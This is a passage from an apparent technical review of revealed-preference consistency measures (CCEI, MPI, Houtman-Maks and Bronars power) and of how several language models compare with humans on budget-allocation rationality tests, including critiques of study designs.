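Kader proposes estimating the mean and median by random sampling. Each draw puts the rounds in a random order and forms (T − 1)² cycles from it, or 576 for 25 rounds. Short cycles turn up more often than long ones, so he weights each cycle to correct for this. He leaves out cycles that do not violate GARP. He tested the method on 26 weeks of grocery purchases by 494 households, of which 396 violated GARP. Across those 396, the estimated mean MPI averaged 0.0607, compared with 0.0610 when counting only cycles of up to four rounds. The minimum averaged 0.034 and the maximum 0.094. Most violations in these data were short cycles, so counting only short cycles would be less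 reliable for a run dominated by long ones.

The mean MPI can also fall when a model adds a small contradiction, because it averages over violation cycles only. If a run has one cycle with an MPI of 0.125 and the model then adds an unrelated one of 0.005, the mean falls to 0.065, which looks like an improvement. The maximum stays at 0.125 and is easier to compute, so it is the better choice for comparing language models.

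None of the versions avoids the jumps that Andrews warns of. The original example shows such a jump when only the round 2 answer changes. If the model puts 67 points into A, its bundle is (33.5, 33), which would have cost 99.5 points in round 1. The model passes up savings of 0.5 and 20 points, so the MPI is 0.1025. If the model puts 66 points into A, its bundle is (33, 34), which would have cost 101 points in round 1. The contradiction disappears and the MPI drops to 0. The same one-point change raises the CCEI only from 0.995 to 1, while the HMI jumps from 2/3 to 1. A training penalty based on the MPI would therefore change abruptly between these two answers.

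### Two runs that the indices rank in opposite orders

Suppose two models face the same 25 budgets. In 13 rounds the returns on A and B are 1 and 0.5, and in the other 12 they are 0.5 and 1.

In every round but one, the first model puts 80 points into A and 20 into B, which gives it (80, 10) in the first group of rounds and (40, 20) in the second. These choices are consistent. In one round of the first group, it swaps the two amounts and gets (20, 40). In that round (40, 20) would have cost only 80 points, and in each of the 12 rounds of the second group (20, 40) would also have cost only 80. The swapped choice therefore contradicts 12 others, and dropping it makes the run consistent.

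The second model targets equal amounts of A and B. Spending 33⅓ points on the good with the better return and 66⅔ on the other would give it exactly 33⅓ units of each. It rounds to 33 and 67, and gets (33, 33.5) in the first group and (33.5, 33) in the second. Each of these bundles would have cost 99.5 points in the other group's rounds, so every round in the first group contradicts every round in the second. That makes 156 contradictions, each with a saving of half a point on both sides. Removing them all requires dropping one whole group, so the analyst can keep at most 13 rounds.

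| | CCEI (1 is best) | Maximum MPI (0 is best) | HMI (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swapped answer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Rounded answers | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.52 |

The model that rounds scores better on the CCEI and the MPI, while the model that made one bad mistake scores better on the HMI. The example exaggerates the effect of rounding because it uses only two different budgets, whose lines cross exactly at the model's preferred bundle. With random returns, far fewer pairs of lines would cross so close to the chosen bundles.

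A language model is likely to produce the first pattern through an arithmetic slip. If it swaps two numbers, misplaces a decimal point or misidentifies the cheaper good, a single answer ends up far from where the others would put it. Rounding produces the second pattern, in which many answers are slightly off. If the unrounded answers are consistent and all returns are between 0.1 and 1, as in the design that Chen and colleagues used, rounding to the nearest point changes what a bundle would cost in another round by less than 5 points. That is too little to bring the CCEI down to 0.95 on its own. Rounding to the nearest ten could change the cost by almost 50 points, so an analyst should check how coarse a model's answers are before attributing violations to arithmetic slips.

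### The Varian and minimum cost indices

Two further indices combine the number of contradictions with their size. The Varian index uses a separate efficiency level for each round, with the levels set as close to 1 overall as GARP allows. Dean and Martin's minimum cost index deletes individual comparisons between bundles instead of whole rounds. It is the smallest total saving passed up in any set of deletions that removes all violations, divided by all spending in the run. In the three-round example, lowering round 1 to 0.95 is enough, so the average Varian level is 0.983 and the minimum cost index is 5/300, or about 0.017. In the 25-round runs, the average Varian level is 0.992 for the swapped answer and 0.998 for the rounded answers, and the minimum cost index is 0.096 and 0.031 respectively. Both indices rank the two runs in the same order as the CCEI but put them much closer together.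 Computing either index is NP-hard in general, as Cherchye and colleagues prove for the Varian index and Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proves for the minimum cost index. Demuynck and Rehbeck provide integer programmes for both.

### Reading and comparing published values

The best possible score differs between papers and indices. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, describe a Houtman-Maks-type index as the largest consistent fraction of rounds, so 1 is best. Cherchye and colleagues use the number of rounds kept, so 25 is best in a 25-round run. Boodaghians and Vetta count the rounds that must be removed, so 0 is best. If one round out of 25 must be removed, the score could therefore be 0.96, 24 or 1. The best score is 0 for the MPI and the minimum cost index, and for the CCEI when an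 author reports it as 1 − CCEI.

Chen and colleagues computed the HMI, the MPI and the minimum cost index alongside the CCEI for GPT-3.5-Turbo and their human subjects. GPT was more consistent than the humans on every index for risk, time, social and food choices. The CCEI difference was significant at p < 0.01 in every domain, but Chen and colleagues report only p < 0.1 for the other indices, which is weaker evidence. If GPT and the humans were equally consistent, a difference at least as large would occur by chance in up to one comparison in ten at that threshold.

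Some agreement was to be expected, because a run that satisfies GARP gets the best possible score on all four indices, and most of GPT's runs in the standard format satisfied it. The indices could differ only on the size of the violations in the remaining GPT runs and among the humans. The three extra indices make it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of the CCEI, but they are calculated from the same choices, so they add no new evidence about the model's behaviour.

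## How have language models scored?

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the most complete scores. In a study published in *PNAS* in December 2023, Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 budget decisions from this model, with 100 runs of 25 rounds in each of four domains (risk, time, social and food choices). Most runs satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was at least 0.997 in every domain. Four models from 2024 and 2025 have since averaged between 0.953 and 1.000 in a similar design. A short search found no such scores for models from 2026.

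### The design of the 2023 experiment

In the standard format, in which the model can split the 100 points freely, Chen and colleagues stated the returns to two decimals and sent the 25 rounds one after another. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to 0. At that setting the model always produces the most probable next word, so the same prompt should bring the same or nearly the same answer every time.

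In the opening message, Chen and colleagues told the model that it had to answer in every round and that a missing answer would count as a random choice. They did this because the model might otherwise reply that, as an AI, it could not make decisions. They also asked three comprehension questions in each domain, such as how many dollars 90 points in A and 10 in B would return if each point returned 0.8 dollars in A and 0.2 in B. They repeated each question 25 times and found no misunderstandings.

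For comparison, they gave the same tasks to 347 people recruited in July 2023 as a representative sample of the US population. They randomly assigned each person to the standard format or one of two variants. The observation counts in their regressions imply that 115 people faced the standard format. Each person made 25 decisions in each of the four domains, and the median person spent about half an hour on the whole experiment, which leaves at most 18 seconds per decision. One participant in thirty received a bonus that depended on a single randomly drawn decision. The food choices were hypothetical.

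### GPT-3.5-Turbo against 115 people

| Domain | GPT runs that passed GARP | People who passed GARP | Mean CCEI, GPT | Mean CCEI, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 61% | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89% | 79% | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | 81% | 52% | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92% | 43% | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The human pass rates follow from the power analysis in the study's appendix. Chen and colleagues treat passing GARP and having a CCEI of 1 as equivalent. But with returns given to two decimals, a run that violates GARP can still have a CCEI of 1 because of a tie. If they counted passes by the CCEI, slightly fewer runs may have passed GARP than they reported.

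We can use these means to calculate the average CCEI of the failing runs, because every passing run has a CCEI of 1. In the risk domain, the mean is 0.002 below 1, which is a total shortfall of 0.2 over 100 runs. Five runs failed, so their average is about 0.96. The average for failing runs is about 0.97 in the time domain, 0.98 in the social domain and 0.99 in the food domain. The people who failed averaged between 0.93 and 0.95. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore failed less often than people did, and its violations were usually smaller, though only slightly so in the risk domain.

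The social domain had the most failures, 19 compared with 5 in the risk domain, even though the two mean CCEIs differ by only 0.001. The arithmetic is the same in both domains, so the difference in failures presumably comes from the wording of the task.

Chen and colleagues also compared the model with 19 earlier papers on human subjects, in which the average CCEI ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with an overall mean of 0.918. This comparison is looser because the earlier papers used different budgets and numbers of rounds, and some analysed grocery purchases instead of laboratory choices. The 115 people in the parallel experiment scored well above 0.918 in every domain, which suggests that the score depends on the task as much as on the people. The parallel experiment is the better comparison, though its small stakes may mean that it understates how consistent people can be.

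### What are 100 runs a sample of?

Chen and colleagues ran one model 100 times at temperature 0, where it had almost no randomness. The runs differed because they drew different budgets for each. The runs are therefore a sample of budget sets, not of subjects, and a pass rate of 95% estimates how often 25 random budgets of this kind reveal no contradiction in the same model's choices.

The estimate is fairly precise. The 95% confidence intervals, which reflect how much the result would vary if the experiment were repeated with new budgets, run from about 89% to 98% for the risk domain and from 72% to 87% for the social domain. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two. A thousand more runs would narrow these intervals but would add no information about another model, or about GPT-3.5-Turbo with a different prompt.

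If all the runs come from one chooser, we can also test whether its choices are consistent across runs. This would make no sense if each run came from a different person, because two people can have different tastes without either being inconsistent. But if a model's answer depends only on the current budget, the analyst could pool all 2,500 rounds of a domain into one data set. The pooled data set has 3,123,750 pairs of rounds, and the separate runs test only 30,000 of them, less than 1%.

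Pooling the runs can't raise the CCEI above that of the worst single run, because every contradiction within a run remains when other rounds are added. In the risk domain the five failing runs average about 0.96, so the pooled figure is at most about 0.96 and may be much lower. The 95 passing runs and the five failing runs come from the same decision maker, which therefore violates GARP. No person in the experiment answered 2,500 rounds, so there is no human figure to compare with this one. Pooling would also be harder to interpret if the model had access to its earlier answers within a run, because its choices might then depend on those answers as well as on the budget.

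### What the t-test can show

To compare the model with people, Chen and colleagues used a two-sample t-test, which in its usual form computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two mean CCEIs, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs and people. The denominator estimates how much the difference in means would vary across repeated samples. A large t means that sampling variation alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The difference was significant at p < 0.01 in all four domains.

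The human standard deviation in this formula includes differences between people, because a new human sample would bring new people as well as new budgets, while a new sample from the model would bring only new budgets. The test therefore supports the claim that this one model, under this one set of prompts, has a higher average CCEI on budgets of this kind than the US population that the human sample represents. It doesn't support the claim that language models in general are more consistent than people, which would require a sample of models.

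The claim is also about averages. In the time domain, 79% of the people had a perfect score, so the typical person did as well as the typical run. If we compare pass rates there instead of mean CCEIs, the model scored 89% and the people 79%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in twenty experiments. A minority of people with larger violations pulled the human average down considerably. The four significant results are not independent, because the same people and the same model took part in every domain.

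### Higher temperatures

Chen and colleagues repeated the test at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and the CCEI stayed about the same. But the answers varied more, as shown by the wider spread of the utility parameters estimated for each run. The share of invalid responses, which Chen and colleagues excluded, also rose, to 4.7% at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8% at 1.

Leaving out invalid answers may make the model look more consistent than it is. If only the invalid rounds were dropped, a run at temperature 1 would keep about 22 or 23 of its 25 rounds on average. The number of pairs of choices that could contradict each other would fall from 300 to about 244, which would make the test easier to pass. The effect would be larger if the model tended to give invalid answers on the budgets where its valid answers would have been most erratic. The result therefore applies only to the model's valid answers,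 and anyone repeating the test should publish the share of invalid answers next to the score.

When the temperature is above 0, runs differ because of both the budgets and the model's own randomness. An analyst could separate these effects by giving the model the same 25 budgets many times, since variation between those runs would come from the model alone.

### GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models

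Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested four later models in the risk and social domains, again with 100 runs of 25 rounds each, using each model's default temperature. Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong worked on both this study and the 2023 one. The mean CCEIs were as follows, with the 2023 figures for comparison.

| Chooser | Temperature | Risk | Social |
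|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2023 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| People, 2023 | | 0.980 | 0.967 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored significantly higher than the people in the 2023 experiment in both the risk and social domains, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in the social domain. Llama-3.1-8B scored significantly lower than people in the risk domain. All four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers.

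The two models with the lower scores are also by far the smallest, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Size is a plausible explanation, but with four models from four developers, its effect can't be separated from differences in training. Temperature alone doesn't explain the pattern, since GPT-4o ran at the highest setting and still averaged 1.000 in the risk domain.

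The increase from 0.998 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 1.000 for GPT-4o does not show progress between generations. In the social domain, the older model has the higher score. Scores this close to 1 also leave almost no room for improvement, and rounding can hide a failure. If 99 runs pass and one has a CCEI of 0.96, the mean is 0.9996, which rounds to 1.000.

The two studies also used different procedures. Wang and colleagues told the models that one round would determine a hypothetical payment, showed them a worked example and required answers in a fixed data format. They asked the questions one at a time and included the earlier dialogue each time, so a model could see its previous answers. They discarded invalid answers and continued until they had 25 valid ones, so no run was shortened. Only Llama-3.1-8B gave any invalid answers, and only in one run.

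Wang and colleagues calculated from the variation in the 2023 data that 24 runs in the risk domain and 18 in the social domain would be enough to detect a CCEI difference of 0.01. Their 100 runs are more than sufficient. Because each run costs little, researchers can do enough of them to make very small differences between models statistically significant, and must then decide whether a difference of 0.01 is large enough to matter.

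Wang and colleagues also report that all four models pass a form of Turing test. In each trial they drew one score from a model and one from the human sample, and asked which was more likely to have come from a human. This is a weak test of resemblance because 61% of people scored exactly 1 in the risk domain, by far the most common human score. A model that scores 1 in every run will therefore always be rated at least as likely to be human as the person it is compared with, regardless of which allocations produced its score.

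### Do personas change the score?

Chen and colleagues replaced the "human decision maker" in the opening message with eight others, including a woman, a young child, an elderly person, a person with a college education and an African American person. The CCEI of GPT-3.5-Turbo did not change significantly. Among the human subjects, however, non-white participants scored 0.031 lower than white participants, and there was weaker evidence that people under 25 and over 54 scored lower.

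Chen and colleagues take the absence of a persona effect as some reassurance that the quality of the model's decisions does not depend on who it is told to be. The same result is a drawback for researchers who want the model to stand in for different groups of people, because the model did not reproduce the differences between those groups. The score was also so close to the maximum of 1 that a persona could have changed it noticeably only by lowering it.

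In the later study, Wang and colleagues assigned 14 personas, including occupations with descriptions of their tasks, to all four of their models in both domains. They also found no significant change from the default in any of the 112 comparisons, even for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores had room to rise. Andrews, however, cites a 2025 paper by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. This disagreement about occupations may be due to differences in the models or the prompts. Both studies that tested plain demographic labels found no effect.

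### The PyGAAMAS scores

*PyGAAMAS*, a public software repository for testing the social behaviour of language models, covers more models than either study. Its developers ran a similar investment task 30 times per model at temperature 0. They report a CCEI of 1.0 for GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and somewhat lower values for Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Mixtral. Llama 3 scored between 0.2 and 0.74, and an entry labelled only "DeepSeek-R1" scored between 0.15 and 0.83.

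These numbers are probably not comparable with the others, because the repository's documentation defines prices and bundles incorrectly. It uses the return as the price instead of the inverse of the return, and the points as the bundle instead of the units received.

The *PyGAAMAS* definitions can make consistent choices look inconsistent. Suppose that the returns on A and B are 1 and 0.5 in the first round and 0.5 and 1 in the second, and that a model puts 80 of its 100 points into whichever asset returns more. It receives (80, 10) in the first round and (10, 80) in the second. At the standard prices, each bundle would have cost 170 points in the other round, so neither was affordable and the choices are consistent. The *PyGAAMAS* definitions use returns as prices and points as quantities. The model's first-round allocation then costs 1 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90, and its other allocation would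 have cost 1 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60. The second round gives the same two figures, so each allocation is strictly revealed preferred to the other, and the CCEI is 60/90, or 0.67.

Under these definitions, any model that gives more points to whichever of A and B returns more violates GARP. A model that always answers 50 and 50 scores a perfect 1, because all its bundles are identical. If the code follows the documentation, the low scores may belong to models that responded sensibly to the returns, and the perfect scores to models that ignored them. Recomputing the index from the original allocations at standard prices would show whether this happened. Until someone does that, the scores are not good evidence about any of these models.

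### Which models have no score?

Five models have usable scores from budget lines: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The newest dates from March 2025. The short search found none for any Claude or Gemini model, or for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. Andrews's August 2026 review of the evidence still reported budget-line scores only for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Researchers have tested newer models for consistency in other ways. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 25,920 calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked about each separately, even at their highest reasoning settings. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. A budget test uses the same type of question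 in every round of a run, so it could not detect this reversal, and these models might still score 1 on it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes the numerical scores a model computes for each menu option before it answers and treats them as utilities. Every model tested preferred more to less, and their rankings were mostly transitive (a model that ranked x above y and y above z usually also ranked x above z). These results are consistent with high efficiency scores on budget lines, but the paper did not measure those scores.

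Models did less well in the widest comparison, in which Seror tested 39 of them on moral questions. Only seven were more consistent than 95% of randomised data sets, and about two would be expected to reach that mark by chance. The questions and pass mark differ from those of a budget test, but the result suggests that consistency over points and prices may not extend to other choices.

It is also unclear whether newer models should score higher or lower. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues (2026) in which models followed the axioms of expected utility more closely when they reasoned more before answering. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like responses in tasks about preferences. People have scored lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo on budget lines, so a model that answered more like a person could also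 score lower. Running the test 100 times in one domain takes only 2,500 short answers, about a tenth of the calls in the gambling experiment.

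## How often would random choices pass the same test?

A CCEI of 0.998 is impressive only if careless choices on the same budgets would usually score much lower. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. In a budget test the hypothesis is that the chooser maximises a utility function, so the analyst has to specify how a chooser who doesn't would behave. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed the alternative that most economists still use, a simulated chooser that picks at random.

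### Bronars's method

For two goods and a budget of 100 points, the method works as follows.

1. Take the prices of every round in a run.
2. For each round, draw a number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Put 100u points into A and the rest into B.
3. Convert the points into bundles and test the whole run for GARP.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with fresh draws.
5. Divide the number of simulated runs that violate GARP by the total number. The result is the Bronars power of those budgets.

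With three or more goods, the analyst draws one such number, u, for each good, computes −ln u, and divides each result by the sum of the results to get the budget shares. *GARP-EFM* (2026) draws random three-good bundles from the same distribution as a baseline for a model that forecasts consumers' purchases.

Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, traces the random chooser to Gary Becker's 1962 model of irrational behaviour, in which a consumer is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line. The consumer ignores prices, but prices still affect the quantities bought because the same spending buys fewer units of a more expensive good. Becker used the model to show that average demand for a good can fall as its price rises even if nobody is optimising.

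We can work out the Bronars power of the original three-round example without a simulation. Rounds 1 and 2 conflict only if each choice falls on one particular third of its budget line. With random choices this happens in one run out of nine, so the power of these two rounds is 11%. Round 3, where the two returns are equal, adds two further ways to fail:

- More than 75 points on A in round 3 conflicts with fewer than 60 points on A in round 1.
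- More than 75 points on B in round 3 conflicts with fewer than 60 points on B in round 2.

The probability of at least one conflict is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1/9, or 36%. A model that satisfied GARP in these three rounds would have done no better than 64% of random choosers.

For longer runs, analysts need the simulation, which has sampling error. If the true power is p and the analyst simulates S runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/S). With a power of 99.9%, 10,000 simulated runs give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. With only 1,000 runs, it is about 0.1 points, as large as the 0.1% pass rate the analyst is trying to measure.

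### Failing GARP and scoring low are different things

Bronars power applies to a pass-or-fail test, but studies of language models mostly report mean CCEIs. A random chooser that violates GARP may still have a high CCEI, so the analyst also needs to know the distribution of random choosers' scores.

Rounds 1 and 2 of the example show the difference. The cost ratio of bundle 1 at round 2 prices is 0.5 plus 1.5 times the share of points that the chooser gave to A in round 1. The other ratio depends in the same way on the share given to B in round 2. The CCEI is below a level c only if both ratios are, and for c between 0.5 and 1 this has the probability

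((c − 0.5)/1.5)².

At c = 1 the formula gives 11%, the Bronars power. At c = 0.95 it gives 9%, so 91% of random choosers score at least 0.95 on these two rounds. The mean CCEI of all random choosers is 0.98. A model with a CCEI of 0.95 would meet Varian's customary threshold but do worse than most random choosers.

The relevant figure is the share of random choosers that score at least as well as the model. Hjertstrand made a similar comparison for an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, in which 76 people divided money between themselves and someone else in 50 rounds. Using a procedure that he and Jan Heufer had proposed in 2017, he computed each person's CCEI, simulated 1,000 random choosers, and counted how many violated GARP at that efficiency level, which means they scored lower than the person. For at least three-quarters of the people, practically every random chooser scored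 lower. For one person, only 44% did, so more than half of the random choosers were at least as consistent.

### Random choosers on GPT-3.5-Turbo's budgets

Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on budgets drawn in the same way as those they gave to GPT-3.5-Turbo and to people, and 99.9% of the random choosers violated GARP. Each random chooser faced its own set of budgets, so this figure is an average over many sets, some of which may have been less demanding than others. How demanding a set is depends mainly on where its budget lines cross.

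They then used the random choosers in two further measures. Predictive success is the share of real subjects that satisfy GARP minus the share of random choosers that do. The Selten score is a subject's CCEI minus the average CCEI of random choosers on that subject's own budgets. Both draw on the economist Reinhard Selten's argument that a theory deserves credit for correct predictions only to the extent that it rules out other outcomes.

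| | Predictive success, GPT | Predictive success, people | Mean Selten score, GPT | Mean Selten score, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 94.9% | 60.8% | 0.279 | 0.262 |
| Time | 88.9% | 79.0% | 0.274 | 0.266 |
| Social | 80.9% | 52.1% | 0.275 | 0.247 |
| Food | 91.9% | 43.4% | 0.281 | 0.244 |

On these budgets, predictive success is only 0.1 percentage points below the pass rate, so it adds almost no information. It is more useful for comparing experiments with different budgets. In an experiment on giving by Andreoni and Miller, 129 of 142 people (91%) satisfied GARP over 8 rounds, and 29 of 34 people (85%) in a second group did so over 11 rounds. Hjertstrand puts the Bronars power at 74.3% for the first set of budgets and 93.9% for the second, which means random choosers would pass 25.7% and 6.1% of the time. Subtracting these rates gives a predictive success of 65% for the first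 group and 79% for the second, so the second group scores higher despite its lower pass rate.

Chen and colleagues plot the distribution of the random choosers' CCEIs, which lies below the distributions for GPT and people in every domain. Subtracting the mean Selten score from the mean CCEI gives the random choosers' mean. In the risk domain, GPT's mean CCEI was 0.998 and its mean Selten score was 0.279, so random choosers on the same budgets averaged 0.719. For people, the same subtraction gives 0.980 − 0.262 = 0.718. The eight subtractions, one for GPT and one for people in each domain, all give between 0.718 and 0.723.

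A random chooser therefore averages about 0.72 on these budgets, only 0.28 below a perfect score of 1. In every domain, GPT's score was about 99% of the way from the random average to a perfect score. People's scores were 93% of the way in the risk domain, 95% in the time domain, 88% in the social domain and 87% in the food domain.

This leaves little room for GPT to score above people. Even a model that never violated GARP would have beaten the human mean CCEIs by only 0.015 to 0.037, and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat them by 0.012 to 0.036. The budgets are demanding enough to distinguish GPT from a random chooser, but a later model could not have extended GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead over people by more than a few thousandths.

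The gap between GPT and people looks much wider on predictive success than on the Selten score, because predictive success counts a run with one tiny violation as a complete failure. In the risk domain, GPT leads people by 34 percentage points on predictive success but by only 0.017 on the Selten score. The two figures are compatible if many people make small mistakes, as the high CCEIs of the people who failed suggest. Either measure alone would give a misleading idea of the difference.

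The Selten score also corrects for chance differences in how easy the budgets are. In the time domain, GPT's lead over people is 0.012 on the raw CCEI and 0.008 on the Selten score. Random choosers scored slightly higher on GPT's budgets than on people's (0.723 against 0.719), so part of GPT's lead may be due to easier budgets. Rounding and simulation error could also account for some of this 0.004 difference.

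Chen and colleagues report that mean Selten scores are significantly above zero in all four domains. This is a low bar, because a group only has to be more consistent on average than random choosers.

### When only some of the choices are random

A language model is more likely to fail by departing from a sensible pattern in some rounds than by picking uniformly along every budget line. The 99.9% figure applies only to completely random choices, so it may overstate the test's chance of detecting more limited faults. The same concern applies to tests on people. Hjertstrand cites several economists who consider uniform choice too naive to be an attractive alternative to rationality, although Varian has noted that few other alternatives can be applied to the same data.

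Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh add that Bronars's method does not use subjects' actual choices. If the budget lines cross far from where people choose, a violation is unlikely to show up in their choices, even though random choices, which are spread over the whole line, often violate GARP. One response is to compute ex post power, using synthetic choices drawn from those of the real subjects.

Hjertstrand instead mixes the observed choices with random ones. Let w be the share of the budget that a subject spent on A in some round, u a random share drawn as in Bronars's method, and λ a number between 0 and 1. The synthetic subject spends the share

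(1 − λ)w + λu

on A. The number λ is the fraction of spending that the subject leaves to chance. For a given λ, the analyst simulates many such subjects and records how many violate GARP. Repeating this for values of λ from 0 to 1 gives a power curve. At λ = 1 it ends at the Bronars power. At λ = 0 the synthetic choices are the observed ones, so the curve starts at 0 if the subject satisfied GARP and at 1 otherwise.

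Suppose a model splits its points evenly in rounds 1 and 2 of the example. A conflict would then occur only if chance pushed the share on A below one third in round 1 and the share on B below one third in round 2. This cannot happen when λ is one third or less, so the power is zero in that range. The power is 2.8% at λ = 0.5 and the same 11% as before at λ = 1.

Hjertstrand calculated the following averages for three groups of people. The first two columns cover only those who satisfied GARP in the Andreoni and Miller experiment. The last covers all 76 people in the Fisman, Kariv and Markovits experiment, with GARP tested at each person's own CCEI because most violated exact GARP.

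| Spending left to chance (λ) | 8 rounds | 11 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.1% | 7.1% | 41.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 28.7% | 62.1% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 90.9% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 93.9% | 98.5% |

The 11-round test has a Bronars power of 93.9%, meaning that completely random choices would violate GARP 93.9% of the time. If these people had left only half of their spending to chance, however, they would still have satisfied GARP more than 60% of the time. The 50-round test is better at detecting this level of randomness, with an average power of 80%.

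The power varies widely between people, which these averages don't show. In the 50-round experiment with λ = 0.1, it is below 13% for a quarter of the subjects and above 71% for another quarter. Whether a small amount of randomness causes a violation depends on how close a person's choices already are to conflicting with one another.

The drawback of the mixture is that it pulls every choice towards an even split. A subject who spends 90% of the budget on A would spend 70% on average at λ = 0.5. Hjertstrand therefore offers a second version in which the random share has the same average as the observed one. In a two-good test, the variance of the synthetic share is then λ²w(1 − w)/3. This is zero when w is 0 or 1, so if a subject always puts everything into one good, the synthetic choices are identical to the observed ones and the power is zero for every λ. In the 11-round group, the power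 of this version is zero for at least half of the people even at λ = 1, probably because many of them made all-or-nothing choices. The power would also be zero for a language model that always puts all its points into the asset with the higher return.

Hjertstrand leaves it to the reader to decide how large λ may be before a chooser counts as irrational. Chen and colleagues did not compute a power curve for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so their 99.9% shows only that the model was not choosing completely at random. It doesn't show how much randomness the model's choices could have contained without violating GARP.

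### Making rationality prove itself

An ordinary GARP test counts a chooser as rational unless their choices contradict each other. On undemanding budgets, almost everyone passes, whether or not they are rational. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the consumer behaves randomly, and it rejects this in favour of the alternative, that the consumer approximately maximises a utility function, only if the data give strong evidence against random behaviour.

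The random benchmark comes from a permutation method, which shuffles the observed data to break the link being tested and then checks how often the shuffled data look as good as the original. In a two-good budget test, an analyst could shuffle the 25 allocations among the 25 rounds and recompute the CCEI after each shuffle. If at most 5% of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the analyst rejects randomness at the 5% level.

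The probability of wrongly declaring a random chooser rational never exceeds the chosen level. Cherchye and colleagues also prove that the probability of recognising an approximate utility maximiser approaches one as the number of rounds grows (an asymptotic power of one). In a short run, the test may still miss one. On rounds 1 and 2 of the example, 89% of uniform random choosers score 1, so even a perfect run could not pass if it were compared with them.

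The same comparison is easy to pass on the budgets that Chen and colleagues used. Only about one random chooser in a thousand satisfies GARP on those budgets, so the test would reject uniform random choice at the 1% level for any run that satisfies GARP. Most of the people who violated GARP would probably pass too, since their CCEIs were generally still far above the random average. Like the Selten score, this test separates both GPT and people from random choosers but does little to separate GPT from people.

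### Seror's test of moral answers

Seror applied a close variant of this test to language models in October 2024. He gave each model five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly. The model rated its agreement with each statement from 0 to 5. It could give any ratings in the first of the 161 rounds, but in each of the others it had to pick one of 100 sets of five ratings that all satisfied a linear constraint.

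The constraints resemble budgets, with ratings in place of goods. In one round, for example, the five ratings q₁ to q₅ might have to satisfy

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12.

A point of agreement with the first statement then uses twice as much of the budget as a point of agreement with any other statement. The ratings (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 3, 3, 3) both satisfy this constraint.

An ordinary budget test assumes that more of each good is better, which makes no sense for moral ratings because a model's ideal answer may be somewhere in the middle of the scale. Seror therefore measures the ratings from different corners of the scale in different rounds. From the corner (5, 0, 5, 5, 5), the quantities are how far the model goes below 5 on statements 1, 3, 4 and 5, and how far it goes above 0 on statement 2. Each of the five price vectors doubles the price of one statement, so the ratings (3,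 2, 3, 3, 3) satisfy the constraint from this corner, since 2 × 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12. Combining the five price vectors with the 32 corners gives the 160 rounds. If the model's unconstrained answer is already within the limit from some corner, Seror switches to the opposite corner, so that moving away from the corner always means moving towards the model's stated ideal.

The lists also limit a model to 100 options, which may not include its preferred answer, whereas it could pick any point on a budget line. Even a model with perfectly stable preferences might then violate GARP. This is one reason Seror compares each model with random choices from the same lists.

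For every model, he generated 1,000 data sets by randomly drawing one of the 100 options in each round that the model had answered. He then counted how many had a CCEI at least as high as the model's. If at most 5% did, the model passed at the 5% level. Random choice was a realistic alternative. Some models wrote that they were selecting at random, and several chose "Option 1" throughout, which was equivalent to choosing at random because he reshuffled the options every round.

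| Significance level | Models that passed | Expected if all 39 chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |

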